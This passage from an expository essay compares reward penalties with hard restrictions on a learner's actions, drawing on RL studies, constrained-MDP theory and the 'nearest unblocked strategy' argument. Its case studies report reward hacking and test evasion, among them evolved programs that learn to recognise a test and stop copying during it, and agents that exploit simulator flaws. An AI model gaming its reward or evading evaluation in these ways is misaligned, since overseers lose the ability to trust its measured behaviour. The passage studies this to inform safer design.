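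A reward that suits one learner may not suit a better one. In the three-state example, a bonus for staying at the means might help a beginner reach that state, but a more thorough learner would stay there and collect the bonus for ever. A potential is safer in this respect because, as the learner plans further ahead, the leftover term matters less and the learner's choices move closer to the best ones under the original reward.

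### What removed actions cost

Shaping also looks better the more a learner loses by having its actions restricted, and this loss varies a great deal between tasks. Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, compare choosing which actions to make available to a pharmacy deciding which medicines to stock. A small stock is easier to learn about, but some patients will need a drug the pharmacy doesn't have.

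In the simplest version of their model, the learner chooses one action in each of N rounds. If all K actions are available, its total loss compared with always choosing the best action is at most

> C × √(K × N × log N)

where C is a constant. If only k of the actions are available, the loss is at most

> C × √(k × N × log N) + N × e

where e is the average loss per round from leaving out the best action. The cost of learning grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but the learner pays e in every round.

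Suppose there are 10,000 actions, the designer keeps 100 of them, C is 1 and e is 0.5. The smaller set then has the lower limit on losses for about the first 420,000 rounds, and the full set does after that. Actual losses could be well below either limit, so the crossover is only illustrative, but it shows why a restriction that helps in a short run can hurt in a long one. Zhou and Mannor themselves favour a restricted set, and they designed their algorithm to keep e small by including actions that are close to the best one for most cases.

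Kanervisto and colleagues found that removing actions mattered in some games but not in others. In the shooting game *Doom*, they gave agents four sets of buttons. The smallest allowed only moving forward, turning left and, in the fighting task, attacking. These are enough to complete every task, because an agent can face right by turning left most of the way round. The larger sets added turning right, then moving backward, then stepping sideways. Agents did better with more buttons in the harder tasks, collecting medical kits in a maze and fighting enemies. The slow substitutes probably hurt agents more in these tasks, where they had to stay alive.

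In other games, removing actions helped. In *Obstacle Tower*, a 3D platform game, agents learned more slowly when they could move backward. In *StarCraft II*, a strategy game with hundreds of basic actions, removing the unnecessary ones improved the final results in a task of building marines and sped up learning in a task of gathering resources, but made no difference in two simpler tasks. Coarser controls could help too. In *Doom*, agents with continuous mouse control learned only the simplest of three tasks, so the mouse's finer aim didn't help them in the other two.

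Kanervisto and colleagues advise designers to start with only the necessary actions and add others back once the agent can learn. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a method that unlocks actions gradually during training. The method greatly reduced the experience that agents needed in *StarCraft* and in simulated control tasks. A temporary restriction like this can make early learning easier without permanently excluding any action.

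The proportion of actions removed is a poor guide to how much performance an agent loses. In another study in the survey, Woo and Sung removed 99.67% of all state-action combinations in a 5×5 version of tic-tac-toe, and their agent did as well as an unrestricted one. *Where to Intervene* (2025) found that agents with a selected subset of actions outperformed agents with the full set in simulated control tasks, even when the unrestricted agents had larger neural networks. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the actions.

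By contrast, *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) shows how much damage targeted removals can do. In one experiment, an agent on a 5×5 grid tried to reach a goal while an opponent tried to intercept it. The agent averaged a reward of 0.70 with all its moves and 0.71 when it could never move up, because it found other routes. The average fell to 0.04 when each move had a 30% chance of being unavailable, and to −0.58 when a second learning program chose which move to remove in each position. The pattern was similar in the largest version of poker, where the average result per hand was −0.09 with all actions, −0.63 with random removals and −3.00 with targeted ones. In a smaller version, the agent did not recover with further training under the restriction.

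Kujur estimates the cost of forcing the agent's choice in one state as

> cost ≈ probability of reaching the state × (value of the best action − value of the action that remains)

If a ban lowers the score by 5 points in a position that comes up in one game out of ten, it lowers the average score by about 0.5 points per game. This estimate ignores effects on later positions. Designers don't choose their bans to do as much harm as possible, so the targeted results show a worst case. But a designer who misunderstands the task could ban the best action in a common situation.

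How much accuracy a trained AI model lost under a restriction also depended on which choices the restriction removed. In *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026), a model designs a team of AI agents for each question by adding agents, writing instructions and granting tools. On 500 questions that relied heavily on looking things up, the trained model's accuracy fell by 9.1% when it could only write instructions, but by 1.5% when it could only grant tools. The model had not trained under these limits, so one that had might lose less.

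Robots that learn only limited corrections to an existing controller give further evidence. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, write the robot's action as

> action = base action + λ × learned correction

where λ is typically a small number such as 0.1. *Policy Decorator* (2024) varied this limit in two simulated tasks. Too tight a limit could reduce the final success rate, and too loose a limit slowed down learning. In between, the choice made little difference to the final result. Limits from 0.1 to 0.5 worked about equally well for pushing a chair, as did limits from 0.03 to 0.1 for stacking cubes. The paper also found that only a few critical states needed correction, which may explain why the exclusion cost so little.

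*From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) found even less sensitivity in a robot assembly task, where performance was very similar for values from 0.01 to 1.0. But the size of the learned corrections also changed with the setting, so the setting may not have acted as a firm limit. *RoboPSer* (2026), a study of robots spinning pens, found that learning corrections worked better than learning the full action.

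A tight limit can lead to poor results for reasons other than the actions it excludes. Ma and colleagues found that small corrections are hard to learn because the base action is much larger, which leaves the network that estimates returns barely sensitive to the corrections. Normalising the signals inside that network made learning much faster without loosening the limit.

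## The case that restriction moves the pressure to other loopholes

When a learner exploits a flaw in its reward, the designer can forbid the exploit and leave the reward unchanged. Critics argue that this often leads the learner to find another exploit, because the flaw is still there. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI safety website Arbital.

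The argument is that a learner chooses an unwanted behaviour because nothing else it has found scores as well. A ban blocks that behaviour without changing the reward, and similar behaviours often score well for the same reason. The learner is therefore likely to switch to a close variant that the ban doesn't cover.

Yudkowsky imagines a program whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. Its programmers make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They add a penalty of 100 points for that, so it switches to cocaine. They penalise all the prohibited drugs, and it looks into inventing a new one. They penalise forcing any mind-altering drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After one more penalty, the program goes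 back to helpful chores and the problem seems solved. But it keeps improving until the programmers can no longer change its goals, and then it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Each penalty works until the program can consider more options. The programmers in the story use only penalties, so the argument counts against piecemeal changes to the reward as much as against piecemeal bans.

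Yudkowsky expects restrictions to move the pressure to other loopholes only when a program is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the setting is too complicated for anyone to list every close variant of a banned action, and the designers can't define exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square leaves no loophole, because anyone can check that no other square works in the same way. Chess is much more complicated, but the designers of a chess program can define a win exactly, so they don't have to keep correcting what it treats as good play.

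The page ends by recommending a stricter restriction, under which designers allow only behaviours they have approved, rather than everything except a list of forbidden ones. In a comment on the page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that ad hoc exceptions to an explicit goal look "totally doomed", but expects sensible designers to avoid such systems for that reason. Yudkowsky replies that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a wide range of options anyway.

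### A partial ban on the cleaning robot

The cleaning robot from the first section shows how a ban can make things worse. Its reward is the dirt it collects: 9 units for B (emptying its bin and starting again), 8 for C (knocking over plant pots), 6 for A (cleaning the whole flat) and 5 for D (cleaning only the open floor). The robot chooses the highest-reward option that the owner hasn't forbidden, so if the owner forbids only B, it switches to C.

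| Forbidden policies | Policy chosen | True value | Loss from exclusion | Loss from distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| B | C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B and C | A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | D | 8 | 2 | 0 |

If the owner forbids only emptying the bin, the robot moves from B to C, and the loss from distortion rises from 3 to 10. C is the nearest unblocked strategy because, like B, it makes a mess in order to clean it up, but it does far more damage. Forbidding both B and C removes the loss. Even the clumsy ban on moving or tipping anything, which also rules out A, is much better than the ban on B alone.

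A penalty on B has the same effect as the partial ban. Once the penalty exceeds 1 point, B scores less than 8 and the robot starts knocking over plant pots.

The partial ban does this harm only if three things are true. First, the reward must be flawed. If the robot were rewarded for a policy's true value instead of the dirt collected, it would choose A with or without the ban on B. If the owner then banned A by mistake, the robot would choose D, the best policy left. A ban would not push the robot toward another loophole, because with an accurate reward its second choice is also the designer's.

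Second, an exploit that scores higher than honest work must remain after the ban. If the plant pots held only enough soil to bring C's total to 5 units, the robot would return to A after the ban on B. Third, the learner must be able to find that exploit. A robot that never bumps into a plant pot during training may never discover C.

The second condition is easy to meet when there are many exploits. Suppose 20 exploits outscore honest work, and a ban has a 95% chance of covering each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A thorough learner needs only one, so covering 95% of the exploits doesn't prevent 95% of the harm. But a well-chosen ban may cover many related exploits together, which would make it less likely that any survive.

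### A reward that leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a different flaw, in which the reward correctly captures some of what people value but omits the rest. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes and people want more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever. A robot's reward depends on only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until that reward is as high as possible.

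The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality, which takes more effort. They leave out diversity, which also takes effort to measure, and well-being, which is the hardest to measure. The figures below use an invented starting point and assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

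| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Written reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the true value rises from 16 to 20, as the system's designers hoped. After that, the written reward keeps rising, but the true value falls below 16.

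Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise one that earns reward. They also prove that the final true value can be as low as you like if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This second result requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a common reason for this.

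A wide enough restriction prevents the harm. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the designers set the reward accordingly, any gain in reward is also a gain in true value. In the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources for raising revenue and quality together, so the true value stays at 16. The restriction removes the loss from distortion, but it also rules out the balanced outcome worth 20, so the loss from exclusion is 4.

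If the designers protect only diversity, well-being still falls to zero, while revenue and quality rise to about 5 each. The pressure has moved to well-being, yet the true value ends at 17.1, better than with no restriction or with the full one. So unlike the ban on emptying the bin, a partial restriction can help when there is a limit to how bad the unprotected attributes can get. If well-being could fall much further, the theorem would apply to the three attributes still free to change, and protecting diversity would not prevent a large loss.

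Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of attributes alone. Their other remedy is to keep updating the reward. At each stage, the designers reward the attributes that would add the most true value for the resources used. At the start of the example, an extra unit of resources adds seven times as much value through revenue or quality as through diversity or well-being, so the original reward is a good one until the four attributes are equal. The designers should stop there. Updating the reward works only if the designers can check the state of the world often enough and the robot doesn't waste resources.

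### What happens as an agent gets more tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a similar argument to AI agents that use tools such as web search or a code editor. They adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers who neglect what their employer can't measure. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Its behaviour reflects the following weights:

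> weight on a measured aspect = λ × reward + (1 − λ) × true importance
>
> weight on an unmeasured aspect = (1 − λ) × true importance

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, rather than what the designer wants, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent's division of effort can't be the best one. When extra effort brings diminishing returns and every aspect gets some effort, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured aspects.

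In one example, two aspects are equally important, and the quality of each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ is 0.5 and the reward matches the true importance of the measured aspect, that aspect has a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 0.5. An agent with 10 hours then spends 8 on the measured aspect and 2 on the other. Total quality is about 5% lower than with the best split, which is 5 hours on each.

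Adding tools gives the designer more to evaluate, because the agent can misuse each tool and can also combine tools badly. If every pair of tools adds one aspect of quality, T tools produce

> T + T(T − 1) / 2

aspects. Five tools produce 15, 20 tools produce 210 and 100 tools produce 5,050. A designer who can afford to evaluate two aspects per tool covers 67% of them with five tools, 19% with 20 and 4% with 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. They predict that the same AI model will do worse on unmeasured aspects of its work when it has more tools, but they leave the experiment to future research.

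This supports limiting the number of tools an agent has. Cutting them from 20 to five would raise coverage from 19% to 67%, even if each tool were evaluated no better than before. A third of the aspects would still be unmeasured, so the cut would not eliminate the distortion.

Wang and Huang also conclude that reward hacking becomes more severe without limit as tools are added, but this doesn't follow from their proof. With the same weights and square roots as in the two-aspect example, the share of achievable quality lost is 3.8% with five tools, 5.0% with 20 and 1.7% with 100. The share eventually falls because the agent puts only a small part of its effort into the few measured aspects and spreads the rest evenly. More tools could still do serious harm if some unmeasured aspects mattered much more than others.

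The model also assumes that the unmeasured aspects have no effect on the evaluation. Wang and Huang reject the idea that a single overall score could cover everything, because the agent would receive only one number, but that doesn't make the score inaccurate. The true objective in their model is itself one number, a weighted sum of all the aspects. A score equal to that sum would cause no distortion, though it may be very hard to build.

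### Eurisko and the war game

An early real case comes from a science-fiction naval war game in which players designed fleets under a long, complicated set of rules. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes how the program of that name entered the game's 1981 tournament. Eurisko changed its fleet designs, tested them in simulated battles and drew general lessons from the winners.

Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The fleet also included a tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. If the fleet was losing, this ship could hold the front line alone while the others withdrew for repairs, and then the battle could effectively begin again.

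The organisers changed the rules to remove designs like these. In a draft of proposed changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) suggested abolishing repairs, giving every attack on a small fighter some chance of hitting, and limiting the supply of missiles, which had weighed nothing and never run out. Human players were looking for loopholes too. The rules limited the number of pilots, so many players tried to use robot pilots, and Housman suggested a more specific ban on robots.

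The final 1982 rules prohibited repairs, which made the tiny ship nearly worthless. Eurisko designed a new fleet, mostly of very fast ships with no armour, and its opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot. In a companion paper, Lenat judged that the rule changes had created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole let a damaged ship sink itself to avoid slowing the rest of the fleet.

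The case fits the claim that closing some loopholes moves a search to others, but the second fleet was almost the opposite of the first. Eurisko did carry over a general lesson it had learned in 1981, which was to choose designs that were nearly but not quite extreme. A designer who looked only for close variants of the banned fleet would have missed the new one.

Two details limit what the case can prove about machine learning. First, Lenat checked the program's work about every 12 hours, removed bad rules and claimed 60% of the credit for the win. Second, Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the reward matched his aim. The loopholes were a problem only for the organisers, who had expected more conventional fleets.

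### Blocking an action without blocking its effect

A restriction can also fail because the designer misjudges what it rules out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues with a robot arm and a small box. They used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate programs, to find ways for the arm to move the box to as many places on a table as possible.

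In a follow-up, the researchers disabled the gripper so the arm could not open or close it. They expected the arm only to push the box clumsily. Instead, the search found a fast sweeping movement that struck the box with the gripper, forced the fingers open and left the box held firmly between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

The researchers had removed the command to open the gripper, but other permitted movements could still open it. The search was supposed to find varied positions and did so, so the case doesn't involve a flawed reward. It supports only one part of the relocation argument, that a learner can find a way around a restriction. In a similar case from 1996, a software bug disabled the main motor of a simulated arm. The arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow back and forth until the whole robot turned, although the search took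 five times as long as before.

Restrictions work better when they apply to the unwanted result itself, but programs can still evolve to evade them. Ofria, another researcher in the collection, wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it.

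Ofria then used the same random inputs in the test as in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the programs evolved to perform them only some of the time, so a mutant could pass the test by luck and copy faster afterwards. Finally, Ofria tracked copying rates in the normal environment and removed any program that outpaced its ancestors. This worked, whereas the first two versions had relied on a test that the programs could pass without giving up faster copying.

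Other attempts to close loopholes had mixed results. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, "fixed" a sorting program by making it always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. Its users eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours. A search for new carbon structures placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but they got another physically impossible result and gave up. Researchers remembered these stories because they were surprising, so they can't show how often a fix succeeds.

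Correcting a reward can also move the pressure to another loophole. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that earned reward in *StarCraft II* for damaging enemy units. Some enemies had shields that grew back, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. After the researchers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. Dharna and colleagues advise changing the reward when the scoring is at fault and changing the environment when it contains a bug, but note that the boundary between the two is fuzzy.

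### Learning what the bans have in common

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed that a system should learn the general purpose behind its restrictions. He imagines a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase while hurrying. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one after the next ban. The robot could treat these bans as examples and work out that it shouldn't break vases at all. Even the first ban requires some generalisation, because the robot must recognise white vases in different rooms and lighting.

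Armstrong hopes that a system could infer restrictions that look nothing like its examples, such as a rule against imprisoning children. But it is an open question whether a system could learn to do this without simply learning to manipulate the people who correct it. Arbital gives another reason for doubt: human values may be too complex for any manageable set of examples to cover.

The difficulty appears even with the robot that empties its own bin. The robot could take the ban on B to mean "don't make a mess in order to clean it up", which also rules out the plant pots and leads it to A, worth 10. It could equally take it to mean "don't move or tip anything", which leads it to D, worth 8. Both readings fit the example, and both are better than the literal one, which leads to C. If the owner also showed the robot that it may move furniture to clean underneath, only the first reading would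 fit.

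## Whether a hard limit differs from a large penalty

A penalty on emptying the bin drove the cleaning robot to the plant pots, just as a ban did. One might therefore object that a ban is only a penalty so large that it is never worth incurring, and that shaping and restriction differ only in wording.

The robot's figures support the objection. It collects 9 units of dirt under policy B (the bin), 8 under C (the plant pots), 6 under A (the whole flat) and 5 under D (only the open floor). Suppose the owner penalizes it by a fixed number of units for following certain policies.

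| Policies fined | Fine needed | Policy chosen | Choice under a ban on the same policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | More than 1 | C | C |
| B and C | More than 3 | A | A |
| A, B and C | More than 4 | D | D |

In every row, a large enough penalty has the same result as the ban. So a penalty, like a restriction, can move a learner from one exploit to another. But a smaller penalty can have a different result. A penalty of 2 on A, B and C lowers all three scores equally, so the robot continues with B.

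### When the limit is zero

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the objection for systems that must never enter certain failure states, such as a robot that must never fall over. The proof assumes that each action has a predictable result, that rewards are bounded, and that once failure is unavoidable it happens within a fixed time. Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty above which every best policy avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. Larger penalties work equally well, so the designer doesn't need to find the exact threshold.

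The penalty may still have to be very large. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 10 immediately but makes a crash unavoidable, while the safe route earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 20 steps later counts for about 12% of its size, so it must exceed about 82 for the safe route to be worth more. If the crash comes 50 steps later, the penalty must exceed about 1,940.

Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty, though it works in theory, can discourage exploration and cause numerical problems, so the smallest sufficient penalty is probably best. In the strategy-game experiment with invalid actions, the largest penalty did worst, which fits this warning.

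### When the limit is above zero

Designers can't always ask for zero. Every car journey carries some risk of a crash, and the makers of a video game may want a character to jump sometimes but not constantly. A constrained Markov decision process describes problems of this kind. It adds a cost to the usual states, actions and rewards, and it asks for the policy with

> the highest average return, provided that average cost ≤ d

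where d is the cap. The cap is a restriction, because it limits the permitted set P to policies that cost no more than d on average. But unlike an action mask, it does not settle whether a particular action is allowed. That depends on how often the policy takes costly actions over whole runs.

The standard way to solve such a problem turns the cap back into a price. A Lagrange multiplier, written λ, is a charge for each unit of cost, and each policy receives the score

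> score = average return − λ × (average cost − d)

For any penalty weight, the highest score a policy can reach is at least the best return possible under the cap, because a policy that keeps to the cap scores at least its own return. The *dual problem* is to find the weight that makes this highest score as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference, if any, between the resulting score and the best return under the cap.

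In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019), the authors prove that the gap is zero under three conditions:

- rewards and costs are bounded;
- at least one policy keeps within the cap with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition;
- the learner may use any policy, including random ones.

Randomness matters because mixing policies gives results between those of the individual policies. Suppose a cleaning machine has three settings and its owner will accept an average of at most 5 scratches a week. "Fast" earns 10 a week and causes 10 scratches, "medium" earns 4 and causes 5, and "off" earns 0 and causes none. If the owner must choose one setting permanently, medium is the best that stays within the limit, but no fixed penalty per scratch would make the machine choose it. Medium beats off only if the penalty is below 0.8,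 and beats fast only if it is above 1.2. If the machine may choose at random each week, an equal mix of fast and off earns 5 on average with 5 scratches, which is better than medium, and at a penalty of 1 per scratch no policy scores higher than this mix.

Paternain and colleagues show that for any two policies there is a third whose return and cost are a weighted average of theirs. They conclude that varying the penalty gives the same set of trade-offs as varying the limit. If a neural network can approximate any randomized policy, but not represent it exactly, the gap between the two methods is at most proportional to the approximation error. They admit that many networks in use are less flexible than this, since they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability.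 The gap grew as they made the agent's policy coarser, and with very coarse policies the agent could not learn the task.

### A case in which no fixed price is enough

The zero duality gap means only that the best penalized score equals the best return under the cap. It does not guarantee that a learner given the right penalty will choose the right policy, so it does not prove that a cap is equivalent to a penalty.

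Suppose a learner has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other with a reward and cost of 0. If average cost is capped at 0.5, the best policy takes each action half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. Now suppose a penalty on cost replaces the cap.

| Price per unit of cost | First action, after the price | Second action | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | Always takes the first, at twice the permitted cost |
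| 1 | 0 | 0 | Has no reason to prefer any mixture |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 | Always takes the second, and earns nothing |

The duality gap is zero here because, at a penalty of 1, every policy scores 0.5, which is the best reward possible under the cap. But those policies include the one that always breaks the cap and the one that never gets any reward. Massiani and colleagues use nearly the same example to show that their theorem fails when the designer tolerates some risk. With a cap of zero, any penalty above 1 would have led to the right policy.

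The difficulty arises because the penalty is the same whatever the learner has done before. A penalty of 3 for taking the first action twice in a row would make it best to alternate, and alternating keeps to the cap in the long run. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a broad class of goals that includes constrained problems, and shows that reward functions that stay fixed over time cannot express this class.

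Designers may also dislike that the best policy under the cap is random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, points out that random choices are hard to justify in a self-driving car, because people want to know why the car acted as it did. If the designer rules out random choices, the best policy in the example always takes the second action, and the average reward drops from 0.5 to zero. Even checking whether any non-random policy satisfies a set of caps can be computationally intractable in large problems.

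### Letting the price change during training

Most practical methods adjust the penalty weight during learning, raising it while the learner is over the cap and lowering it while the learner is under. This usually works better than guessing a fixed weight, but it can go wrong in the two-action example. Suppose the weight starts at 0.9 and changes after each round by 0.4 times the amount by which cost exceeds the cap. The learner takes the first action, so the weight rises by 0.2 to 1.1. The learner then switches to the second action, and the weight falls back to 0.9. This cycle repeats forever. The average cost over time is exactly 0.5, but none of the individual policies along the way is the right one.

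The blog post's simulations show the same oscillation, and it recommends changing the policy more slowly than the penalty weight. Most papers that use two learning speeds do the opposite, including the one by Paternain and colleagues. They prove convergence, but the proof concerns the best score at each penalty weight, so it doesn't rule out a policy that never converges.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, compared penalties that adjust during training with hand-tuned ones in a video-game setting. An agent had to navigate to a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy up 99% of the time. The researchers first tested fixed penalties of seven sizes for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. A run counted as good if the agent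 met the requirements and did well at reaching the goal.

| Requirements | Training runs | Good runs with fixed penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

When penalties were low, the agent ignored the requirements, and when they were high, it was distracted from the goal. The constrained method let the designers state the frequencies directly and adjusted a penalty weight for each one. The agent met each requirement when it was imposed alone. When five were imposed together, including limits on speed and jumping, it met them all but failed completely to reach the goal. Roy and colleagues then added a constraint that the agent reach the goal in 99% of runs, and it met all five requirements and completed the task. It learned fastest when the penalty weight on this added constraint also increased the weight of the main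 reward.

None of the 343 penalty runs produced a good policy, although together they used about a billion steps. This favours the constrained method, though not quite as strongly as that count alone suggests. Each penalty run lasted 3 million steps, while the runs with five constraints lasted 10 million. The constrained agent also needed the extra success requirement, which the penalised agents did not have. A finer or more selective search might have found penalties that worked.

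A newer comparison comes from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for an adjustable penalty, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84% at the target, compared with 74% for the closest fixed penalty. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed penalty between two of the values they tried might well have worked, so the experiment shows only that an adjustable penalty is easier to tune.

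Both experiments compare fixed penalty weights with adjustable ones, and neither includes a limit that the learner cannot break. An adjustable weight can also fail when no policy can satisfy the constraint. When Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, the weight kept rising until learning collapsed. They prevented this by limiting each weight to a share of a fixed total.

### Detecting, enforcing and paying

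A penalty works only if it is large enough and the violation is detected. Suppose a sensor detects only one in ten of the times the cleaning robot empties its bin. A penalty of 5 then lowers the robot's score by 0.5 on average, so B still scores 8.5 and beats C. The penalty would have to exceed 10 for C to beat B. An adjustable penalty removes the need to guess the right size, but it depends on the same sensor. If the sensor misses most violations, few are recorded and the penalty stays low.

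A lock on the bin needs no sensor, because the robot can't open the bin. But the designer must know in advance which action to block and have a way to block it. A penalty can apply after the event, which is useful when harm is easier to recognise than to predict. For example, noticing that a vase has broken is much easier than listing every movement that might break one.

A penalised learner also has to break the rules, or learn from another's violations, before the penalty can affect its behaviour, whereas a shield works from the start of training. Adjustable penalties don't solve this problem, since they rise only after the learner has exceeded the cap. The success constraint in the video-game experiment helped because it let the agent pass through rule-breaking policies on the way to a good one. That does no harm in a simulation, but it would be unacceptable for a robot working near people.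 Ramirez and colleagues list methods that keep a model within its limits throughout training, for instance by moving each update back to the nearest permitted point, but these work only when the permitted set has a convenient mathematical form.

A fixed penalty can also become too small when rewards grow. With a penalty of 1.5 for emptying the bin, the robot scores 7.5 for B and prefers C. If it moves to a flat with twice as much dirt, C earns 16 and B earns 18, or 16.5 after the penalty, so the robot goes back to emptying its bin. The lock would work equally well in both flats. An adjustable penalty could rise to match the larger rewards, but only if training continued in the new flat.

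Ramirez and colleagues also argue that hard limits make designers more accountable. Other people can check a stated limit, such as no unsafe responses from a language model, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement just as much but can look like routine tuning. They recommend penalties for preferences, where the designer would accept a violation for a large enough gain.

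### Rules that belong to both routes

Dharna and colleagues find the boundary between flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment fuzzy, because reward definitions and environmental constraints "jointly specify a task". Their clearest example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The playing area originally had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it for ever. The researchers restricted the agents by putting walls around the area, and also penalised them for the distance they went outside it. Either measure could have made running away a losing strategy.

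In the combat tasks in *StarCraft II*, agents learned to leave the area in which the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, and the agents collected the reward. The researchers changed the boundary rules so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues therefore class the exploit as a flaw in the environment, but say they would have called it a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the handover instead. The label depends only on which repair the researchers chose, but the choice matters in practice because agents could have kept using the exploit if the penalty had been too small.

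A rule that ends a run early is harder to classify as a limit or a penalty. In a standard walking task, the run stops if a humanoid robot's torso drops below a certain height. When researchers looking for unusual gaits removed this rule, the robot fell over at once and learned to slide along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule had worked like a ban on sliding, although it never prevented the robot from falling. It only took away the reward the robot could have earned afterwards, so its effect depended on the size of that reward. Roy and colleagues note that a learner that expects penalties for as long as a run continues may try to end the run as soon as possible. The same rule would encourage such a learner to fall over.

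## Whether a smaller permitted set makes a flawed reward safe to maximise

A ban on emptying the bin sent the cleaning robot to the plant pots, but a ban that also covered the plant pots made its flawed reward harmless. Skalse and colleagues offer a general test for such cases. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a permitted set, if the set contains two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

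> J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ is the true objective and J₂ is the written reward. If no policy in the permitted set scores higher than another on J₂ but lower on J₁, a learner restricted to that set can never lower J₁ by raising J₂, whatever path training takes. In this sense, the written reward is safe to maximise.

The household robot from the first section can clean any combination of rooms, and its reward was hackable when only the attic counted towards it. The table compares that case with three others and lists the values for the attic, bedroom and kitchen in that order.

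| Owner's values | Written reward | Safe? | Where the rankings clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | Nowhere |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No | The reward favours the attic alone over the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Nowhere |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No | The reward favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen alone |

Leaving out something people value could be ruinous in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but here it is harmless as long as all the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing the reward includes.

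A safe reward may not lead to the best policy. With the reward in the first row, the robot earns nothing for the kitchen and may leave it dirty, which gives the owner 2 instead of 3. A hackable reward can still lead to the best policy. Suppose the owner values each room at 1, and the written reward is 3 for the attic and 1 for each other room. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning only the other two rooms under the written reward, but lower under the owner's. Cleaning the whole house scores highest under both, so a robot that finds the best policy does what the owner wants.

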